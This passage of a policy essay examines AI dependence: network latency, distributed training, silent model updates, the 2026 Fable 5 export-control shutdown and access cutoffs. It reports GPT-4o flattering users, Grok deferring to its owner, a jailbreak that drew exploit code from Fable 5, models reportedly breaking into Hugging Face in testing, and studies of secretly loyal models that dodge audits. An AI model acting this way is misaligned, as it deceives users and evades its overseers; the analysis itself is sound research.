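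Lower latency gives an advantage in only some uses of AI. A doctor who waits several seconds for a summary will not notice another 60 milliseconds. People in conversation usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns, so once a voice assistant can answer that quickly, users would notice an extra 60 milliseconds. A surgical robot or a self-driving car can't safely depend on a distant machine at all, if only because the connection might fail.

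Distance will matter more for agents as models speed up. In the example, it accounts for about a quarter of the total time when the model generates 3,000 tokens a second. The hospital can avoid nearly all of this delay by running the agent's software in the same data centre as the model. The 2,000 calls then stay inside the building, and only the first request and the final answer cross the ocean. OpenAI already offers hosted tools that let GPT-6 Astra run programs on OpenAI's machines. But the hospital then hands more of its work to the provider, which makes it harder for the hospital to switch to another one.

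A country that builds data centres only to reduce network delay will gain little for most uses of AI. Location matters for other reasons. A government can seize or shut down machines on its territory, and signal delay may also let regulators check where a chip is, because no reply can travel faster than light.

### Training across distant sites

Distance is a much bigger problem for training. In synchronous training, each group of chips computes adjustments to the weights from a different part of the data. The groups then average their adjustments, and none can begin the next step until the average is ready. Developers also split large models across many chips, which must exchange partial results at every layer.

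Suppose one training step needs 400 of these exchanges in a row. Cerebras reports a delay of as little as 2 microseconds between its newest wafers. At that delay, the exchanges add less than a thousandth of a second to the step. If the chips are 6,000 kilometres apart, each exchange takes at least 30 milliseconds, which adds at least 12 seconds to the step.

A developer can avoid those exchanges by keeping a complete copy of the model at each site, but the sites must still send each other their adjustments to the weights. For a model with 200 billion weights, at two bytes per adjustment, that is 400 gigabytes, which takes 32 seconds to send over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. If the calculations in each step take 10 seconds, the chips spend about three quarters of their time waiting. Almost all of that wait is due to the link's limited capacity rather than the 60-millisecond delay.

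Large sites avoid both problems, as long as they can get enough electricity and cooling. Clark reports that Meta built software to coordinate training on more than 100,000 GPUs, and that it shortened each training step of the Llama 4 models by up to 12%. A 12% reduction lets the same chips complete almost 14% more steps a day, which on a 100,000-GPU cluster is equivalent to adding nearly 14,000 GPUs. For comparison, he estimates that the US government's largest supercomputer has about 43,000.

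Low-communication training lets distant sites train a model together by having them exchange data much less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then average their changes and continue from the combined model. In the example, sites that exchanged data every 500 steps would train for 5,000 seconds and then spend 32 seconds on the exchange, losing less than 1% of their time.

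The copies drift apart between exchanges, which could make the combined model worse. In the original experiments, training on eight groups of chips matched the quality of synchronous training with 500 times less communication, but the models had at most 400 million weights. In 2025, the same laboratory published Streaming DiLoCo, which exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues. It reached similar quality on models with billions of weights and needed about a hundredth of the link capacity.

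Outside groups have trained larger models. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. In 2025, it used scattered machines to further train a 32-billion-weight model. This job was easier to spread out because much of it consisted of running the model to produce attempts at problems, which machines can do independently. Both models were much smaller than the leading developers' best models.

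Cruzes's claim that training is hard to move assumes that chips must stay closely synchronised, so these methods weaken it. A group of universities or small countries could combine several modest data centres instead of building a huge one, though they would still need as many chips in total, and probably somewhat more. Large companies can also use these methods to connect their own sites, so data centres may become more geographically dispersed without more organisations controlling them.

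### Running a model locally

A user can eliminate network delay by running an open-weight model on their own computer. *Intelligence per Watt*, a study by researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI that Clark summarises, tested such models on about a million queries. Models that can run on a personal computer correctly answered 88.7% of single questions about everyday and reasoning topics. The best open-weight models matched closed ones on about 23% of queries in 2023 and 48.7% in 2024.

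Those results do not apply to long tasks. If an agent had to get 20 such answers right in a row, with no chance to correct a mistake, it would succeed only about 9% of the time. Closed models remained better at questions that need more reasoning. The researchers also found that an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip, gave 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as Apple's M4 Max, a laptop chip.

Local models can also be much slower. Suppose a laptop reads 500 gigabytes a second from memory and has to read all 25 gigabytes of a model's weights for every token. It can produce at most 20 tokens a second, so the agent in the example would need almost 14 hours. Running the model locally would avoid two minutes of network delay but add about 11 hours of generation time. More expensive machines are faster, as are models that use only part of their weights for each token.

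The hospital's emergency department needs something simpler, because each summary is one answer to one request. If a provider slowed its service or gave other customers priority, a local model might write these summaries well enough, provided the hospital had tested it on medical records and already had it running.

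## What can be done through control of model updates?

The provider of a hosted model can change it partway through a customer's work, such as between one patient's record and the next. Customers will probably notice if they lose compute or the service slows down, but they may keep trusting a model after an update has changed its answers.

### From the developer to the user

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model from changes to the system around it, such as instructions, filters and routing. A provider's chatbot can also behave differently from its application programming interface (API), which customers' own software uses to access the model.

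Changing a model's weights takes the most people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT's models. Staff first train a general model on examples of ideal answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The candidate model then goes through automated tests, safety tests, hands-on testing by staff and a trial with a small number of users.

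By contrast, one person can rewrite the standing instructions in minutes.

| Change | Time to take effect | Who has to agree | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Months of training, then a day or two to roll out | Training and testing staff, and the managers who approve releases | Everyone, if the model gets a new name |
| Further training under the same name | Usually weeks of work, then a day or two | Mostly the same people | Users, if the tone changes; customers who repeat fixed tests |
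| Standing instructions | Minutes to hours | A reviewer, if the developer enforces review | Users, if the effect is blatant |
| Filters | Hours, or longer if the filter needs training | Safety and product staff | People whose requests the filter blocks |
| Routing to another model | From the next request | Staff who run the service | Almost nobody outside |
| Staged release | As fast as the developer adds accounts | Managers | People still waiting, if the developer announces it |
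| Retirement | On a date the developer sets | Managers | Everyone who uses the model |

The entries for training and instructions fit the cases below. The others are rough inferences from how hosted services work, and practice will differ between companies. Customers don't appear in the third column because a provider doesn't normally need their consent.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

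The company's early explanation was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the users in the trial liked the new version, so the company released it. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce the update prominently.

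By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it rewrote the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back before paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own account, which describes a mistake and not an attempt to gain power. Still, it took a single company two days to change how a system responded to hundreds of millions of people, and about as long to change it back.

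### Grok's instructions

The changes to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, are better evidence of deliberate steering. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and X. In February 2025, users found that an instruction had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that xAI blamed an employee.

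Early on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions again, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about how often HBO had changed its name, according to JusticeInfo's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts*. Users posted screenshots the same day. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, but did not say who had made it, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* noted. The company promised stricter review and started publishing Grok's instructions.

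The July changes to Grok came partly from Elon Musk. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). By July 6, Grok had instructions to give "politically incorrect" answers. Soon afterwards, it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

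xAI's explanation was that a software update late on July 7 had accidentally brought old instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, and xAI later removed the code, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the episode to the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI withdrew and then restored on July 15.

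New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the different sets of instructions that xAI had used over time. By July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Instructions evidently give quick but imprecise control. Musk complained that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok through its instructions and that the underlying model was the problem, as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

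The test measured Grok's answers, not their effect on readers. An owner who can change what a chatbot tells people influences them only if they believe it, and these reports don't show how many did.

### Can outsiders detect a quiet change?

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to measure changes in model behaviour. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so the study showed how much an update can change a model's behaviour but did not show that anyone had hidden an update.

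In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and graded ChatGPT's responses over 20 turns. When they tested the same GPT-5 API name two months apart, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The name included "latest", so customers should have expected the model behind it to change, but they could not tell from the name when it had.

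The same study found that GPT-4o behaved harmfully almost twice as often and as strongly through the API as in the chatbot. Most researchers test models through the API because they can automate it, so they may miss what ordinary users see. The sample was small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface.

A customer can run its own tests, but a narrow change is hard to find. Suppose the hospital keeps 200 old records and has the model summarise them again every week. An update then makes the model miss an urgent sign in one record out of 500. The chance that the test set contains at least one affected record is:

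1 − (499 ÷ 500)²⁰⁰ = 0.33, or about one in three

The hospital would need about 1,500 records to raise this to 95%. It would also have to tell the change apart from ordinary variation, since a model may answer the same question differently the second time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that this happened 2.8% of the time with one model and 7.0% with another, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). At those rates, 6 to 14 of the hospital's 200 summaries would differ even if the provider had changed nothing.

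Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much more sensitive method. Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some providers reveal the highest ones. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply, and recorded the logarithms of these probabilities. They then compared the averages from before and after a given moment:

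S = average over all tokens of |mean before − mean after|

The numbers vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged a change only when S was large and far above its usual level for that service. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

Researchers monitored 189 hosted services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, less than one per service per year. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services, which is good evidence that some providers keep their API models stable. Of the companies they asked about earlier suspected changes, two would not share details and two did not reply.

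The method can show that something changed but not what, and it might be triggered by the provider upgrading its chips as well as by a new model. It also requires the provider to reveal probabilities, which only 23% of the services reachable through one large marketplace did.

### Version pinning and open weights

Version pinning means asking for one dated version of a hosted model instead of whichever is current. A hospital could test that version on its records and move to a newer one only after testing it too. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered versioned names, but only five documented that customers could pin one. A customer who uses an unpinned name may get a new model without changing anything. DeepSeek released ten successive versions of its model under the name "deepseek-chat" in 19 months.

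Pinning a model version has two main limits. First, it may fix the weights but not the filters, instructions or routing around them. Microsoft, for example, adds content filters by default to the OpenAI models it hosts, so the same model behaves differently on its platform. Second, providers eventually retire the pinned version. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon planned to offer it until September 10, so a customer who knew about Amazon's version could use the model for almost five more months.

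Customers also have to trust the provider about which model it is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a dishonest provider could substitute, such as a smaller model from the same family or a compressed copy that costs less to run. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers they assessed lets outsiders check that the model answering a request is the one in its published safety tests. Six of the nine also have terms that forbid or may discourage independent benchmarking. One researcher scored the companies, though a co-author checked the evidence.

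With an open-weight copy on its own machines, the hospital can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, to confirm at any time that the weights have not changed. It loses this protection if it pays someone else to run the model. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected, 34 were in open-weight models that companies hosted for others.

A copy that never changes also becomes outdated. The hospital will eventually want newer medical knowledge or a fix for a known fault, and may have to get it from the original developer. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) warns that continuous updates could gradually make a national model dependent on foreigners. Still, the owner of a copy can refuse an update and keep using the old version, while a customer using a hosted model can do so only until the provider retires it.

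### Keeping the strongest version back

Developers can also give different customers different abilities, which is called selective release. For example, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers and released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

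Selective release needs little extra compute. A provider can run one set of weights for everyone and switch filters on or off for each account. It can also route sensitive requests to a weaker model, and if it doesn't disclose this, the customer may think the weaker model's answer is the best that the provider's top model can do.

Models that find security holes help attackers as well as defenders, so there is good reason to restrict them. Giving the makers of widely used software early access lets them repair it first. A hospital without access still benefits from those repairs. But the public version of the model may refuse to probe the hospital's own network, while a bank chosen for access can have its own fully examined.

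The developer decides who counts as a defender, and its own staff usually have the model before any partner does. This gives the developer some power to favour one company or country over another. The sooner a rival releases a similar model without restricting access, the less power the developer has.

### A model with a hidden loyalty

The worst case is a model that secretly serves whoever controls its training. Davidson and colleagues describe one that appears to obey the law and help everyone while advancing the interests of one person or a small group. In their scenario, a chief executive first replaces staff with AI systems that follow orders, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation designs the one after it, until governments and armies are using models with the same hidden aim.

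They stress that this would take AI far more capable than today's, and institutions willing to hand it important work. A much milder event has already happened by accident. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject, to match their views. xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that the model had reasoned that this was appropriate because it was xAI's product. xAI then instructed it to rely on its own analysis. Users could see this deference because it was neither trained to be secret nor limited to rare situations.

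A concealed loyalty would be harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted one in small test models. Auditors who could only question the models mostly failed to find it, especially if they did not know whom the model favoured. Inspecting the training data worked better. The loyalties were narrow and the models much smaller than the leading ones, so the results may not generalise. If they do, the developer holds the most useful evidence, and outside auditors would need permission or legal authority to see it.

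Neither pinning nor open weights solves this problem, because a loyalty present at release is in every copy. Open weights do let many independent people study the model, and they prevent the developer from adding a loyalty to existing copies later.

### What ordinary software updates can teach

Companies already give software suppliers the power to change programs inside their networks. In 2020, attackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program from the American company SolarWinds. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers then broke further into about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the code in December, about nine months after the first infected updates, while investigating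 a break-in to its own network.

FireEye could do this because it had the infected file. A hospital that uses a hosted model receives only the model's answers, so it could not examine the model itself after an incident. The SolarWinds attack also shows that an intruder, rather than the supplier, may control an update.

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers (Microsoft's estimate) when it sent out a faulty file. Some hospitals postponed operations. Many customers had chosen to stay one version behind on CrowdStrike's main program, but that setting did not cover the type of file that failed. A hospital that pins a model's weights is exposed in much the same way, because the provider can still send out a faulty filter.

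CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, which took days. A provider of a hosted model can restore the old version for everyone within about a day, as OpenAI did, because nothing is installed on customers' machines. But the rollback cannot reverse a treatment that a doctor has already chosen based on a bad summary from the model.

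*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that customers should treat a hosted model like any other software component and test each new version before adopting it. This works when the provider announces new versions, but if it changes the model silently, customers can only test continually and may not notice the change quickly.

### Would users, staff or the profit motive prevent abuse?

Users can switch to a competing developer's model, and public complaints work quickly when a change is obvious, as OpenAI and xAI both found. But people don't leave over a change they enjoy or never notice, and users in the GPT-4o trial liked the version that flattered them. A hospital that does notice a change still has to test another model before it can safely switch.

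Employees are a better safeguard when a company trains a new model than when it rewrites an instruction, because training involves many people, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. Rewriting an instruction may involve only one person, and at xAI the review that should have stopped that person failed. Employees who see a problem may also be unable to stop it, as when OpenAI's testers raised doubts about an update and managers released it anyway. As AI systems take over more of the work of building models, fewer employees will be able to notice problems.

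A developer that abuses its customers' trust could lose a lot of money. xAI's behaviour in 2025 fits this argument fairly well. The Decoder reported that xAI's version of Grok for businesses ran without the political instructions and gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. Business customers pay for reliability, so xAI had a reason to keep those instructions out of their version.

The public version had a different purpose, and the owner's views influenced it more. Commercial pressure protects people less when an owner is willing to lose money for a political goal, or expects to gain so much from one act that future sales no longer matter. It may not protect them at all from a government that orders a developer to change a model and keep quiet about it. None of the companies in the cases above described such an order.

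## What happened when access to models was cut off?

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and within hours nobody anywhere could use them. The shutdown lasted nineteen days and is the best evidence so far of what happens when someone cuts off access to a hosted model. It can be compared with several smaller disputes in which companies cut off other companies.

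### Nineteen days

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either of two models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times (2026) reported, citing a copy of the letter that Bloomberg had seen. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality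 in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. His letter did not mention Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards was partly restored before the public one. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

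### Was the order legal?

US export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". Commerce normally sets these controls through published rules, but it can bind a single company immediately with an "is-informed" letter. It has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

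Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows a licence requirement when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using either to exclude every foreigner. Commerce had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred.

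In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the "export" might be. Rozenshtein thinks the model's weights fit the law best, but customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce might instead control dangerous answers, such as working attack code. That could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters worked. Commerce might also treat any use of the running model as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked that power.

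Rozenshtein still calls the legal framework plausible on its face. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls within weeks, which probably left the court with little to decide.

### Why did the government act?

The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's filters. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work. By his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

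Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak with a harmful result. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept very little from a foreign attacker.

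Semafor reported another explanation, that officials were worried about a partner's links to China. The partner was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A related claim was that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

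Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reported that some observers suspected the government was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But on June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. That request was milder than an order backed by criminal penalties, but it suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

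### What customers lost

*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that British lawmakers said hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when access was cut off. Businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks and usually had no claim under their contracts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Some customers may have depended on the model without knowing it. The National Law Review warned that software that automatically adopts a provider's latest model could have been sending requests to Fable 5.

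The damage seems to have been limited, though these accounts do not measure it. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on abilities that only it had, and most could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. The imaginary hospital would have lost an evening if it had kept its older setup, and much longer if it had to test Opus 4.8 on its records first. A shutdown a year after release would probably do more harm, because customers would have rebuilt more of their work around the model.

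Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic says it finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the two models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Any organisation that lost Mythos 5 could still use other models to look for vulnerabilities in its networks, but might miss some that Mythos 5 would have found.

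### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's return therefore required a model update, which reached every customer worldwide after talks that included only Anthropic, its partners and American officials.

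*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic says it also promised to give government testers earlier access and to allocate "significant" compute to government research.

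This looks like coercive leverage, since the government withheld something Anthropic needed and then received commitments from it. How much the shutdown contributed to those commitments is less clear, because Anthropic says some of them continue existing work, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the order that governments should be able to block dangerous models.

The US government also had leverage over Anthropic, not over the foreign customers who lost access. None of these accounts describes Washington asking France or Britain for anything in exchange for access to Fable 5. The case shows that the US government can exclude other countries from a model, but not that it can use the threat of exclusion to change their policies, as Western governments tried to do with Iran and SWIFT.

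### A power without a standard

Rozenshtein is mainly concerned that nobody could tell when the government would use this power. He describes the order as a "standardless" letter based on disputed technical facts, and argues that settling the dispute with Anthropic would still leave it unclear when the government may restrict a model. He writes that Congress should set standards and a process if the government means to treat advanced models as national security assets that it can switch on and off.

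The way the dispute ended supports Maldonado's argument. He points out that the two sides settled it through private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. Other developers cannot tell from the settlement how to avoid the same treatment. Courts also find it harder to check an official who relies on a private judgment about risk than one who has to follow a written rule.

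The best argument for the government is that it may have to act before it is certain. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, contrasts two tests for restricting a model. An incremental-risk test considers what the model adds to the tools attackers already have, while a capability test restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The capability test covers far more models, but agencies can apply it faster. Speed matters because a government can reverse a shutdown but cannot take back a capability once it has spread. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks said, attackers could have used it during two weeks of testing.

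That is a good argument for a short emergency pause, but a weaker one for Commerce's order, which barred only foreigners. A jailbreak is just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal. Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users. Maldonado would have preferred that the government disclose the jailbreak confidentially and give Anthropic a fixed time to fix it before taking stronger action. Sacks says the government did ask for a fix first. There is no public record of those conversations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the milder approach had already failed.

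### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which proposed a shutdown power with clearer limits. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. Lieu also cited Mythos and Fable as a contributing factor, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026).

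Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so that fine might not make it comply.

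The bill might not have covered either incident Lieu cited. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the Hugging Face break-in began during such testing. Fable 5 was three days old, so it had no revenue from the previous year, although regulators might count all versions of Claude as one system. The reported terms also do not remove Commerce's power to send another letter.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials were very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. On November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

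### When companies cut off other companies

AI companies, as well as governments, have cut off customers. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced access to Claude models for Windsurf, which makes a code editor, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf found some capacity elsewhere, promoted Google's Gemini and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. The OpenAI deal then collapsed, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access about six weeks after the cut.

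That September, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned by firms from China or other countries where it does not sell, even if they operate elsewhere. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state, and that they could use Claude to help build competing models. The Chinese developer Z.ai quickly offered to help Claude customers switch to its own models.

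OpenAI gave Cursor, which also makes a code editor, much more warning. SpaceX, which owns xAI, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had bought Cursor. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed November 12 as the date. That gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare, and its users could choose models from other developers.

In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, one of its suppliers, a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Froman recounts in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that Anthropic had tried to stop the US military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Rozenshtein considers the designation legally dubious, and in mid-June Anthropic was still fighting it in court.

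| Case | Who had the final say | Notice | Substitutes | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | None | Opus 4.8 for most users; poorer for Mythos 5 | Access restored; new filter and commitments |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Anthropic | Under five days | Other hosts and models | Access restored in about six weeks |
| Chinese-owned firms, September 2025 | Anthropic | Little or none | Chinese and other models | A standing ban |
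| Cursor, August 2026 | OpenAI | Eleven weeks, as proposed | Other developers' models | Only a plan when OpenAI announced it |
| Pentagon designation, February 2026 | The Pentagon, subject to the courts | Followed a public dispute | Other AI suppliers | Still in court in mid-June 2026 |

These cases strongly support the premise that a holder can exclude others. A developer can close an account within days, and a government with authority over the developer can override the developer within hours. The cases also show that a few actors can be enough to cut off access. Three of the largest cloud companies sold Fable 5, but customers could not get it from any of them once Commerce had acted, because every copy depended on Anthropic's permission.

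The cases give much less support to the premise about substitutes. In every case except perhaps Mythos 5, most of those affected could use another model, though switching had disadvantages for some of them. Windsurf's case shows that even a temporary cut can harm a company, since programmers could move to a rival editor that still offered Claude. But its loss was mainly commercial, and the competition between AI developers that helped cause the cut also gave Windsurf other suppliers.

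The evidence is mixed on whether the power to cut a company off can be converted into concessions. Commerce obtained commitments from Anthropic, but in the Pentagon dispute the company went to court. One difference is that the Pentagon could withhold its own business and some of its contractors', while Commerce could close off the whole world market for Anthropic's best product. Anthropic's limits on Windsurf and Chinese-owned firms were mainly attempts to avoid helping competitors, so they are evidence of exclusion but provide little evidence about coercion.

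### How dependent countries respond

The order upset allied governments. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" before a summit that month. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model without the risk of export controls. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) treat both as competitors' responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising, but Z.ai must have begun training GLM-5.2 before the order. They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of usage on one large marketplace in late 2024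 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Much of that growth probably came before the order.

There is little sign that customers left Anthropic in large numbers. Its revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, just after the shutdown, and it has since put a successor, *Claude Fable 5.2*, on general sale. But a slower change might not show up in revenue yet, because a health ministry that loses trust in American models may keep paying for them while it prepares an alternative.

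Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. The three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to make even allies build their own systems, because they could never fully trust American assurances.

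Europe built Galileo partly because it feared being cut off from GPS, and partly to bring business to its space industry. European governments approved its development in 2002, and it offered its first services in December 2016. A GPS signal from 2002 was still useful by then, so the standard Europe had to match had not changed. A country that took fourteen years to match Fable 5 would end up with an obsolete model.

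Countries that depend on American AI can download an open-weight model in a day and run it if they have the chips. Europe had no such option in 2002, because it could not copy a satellite. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future releases. Even then, other countries would keep the copies they already had.

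## How long does a lead last?

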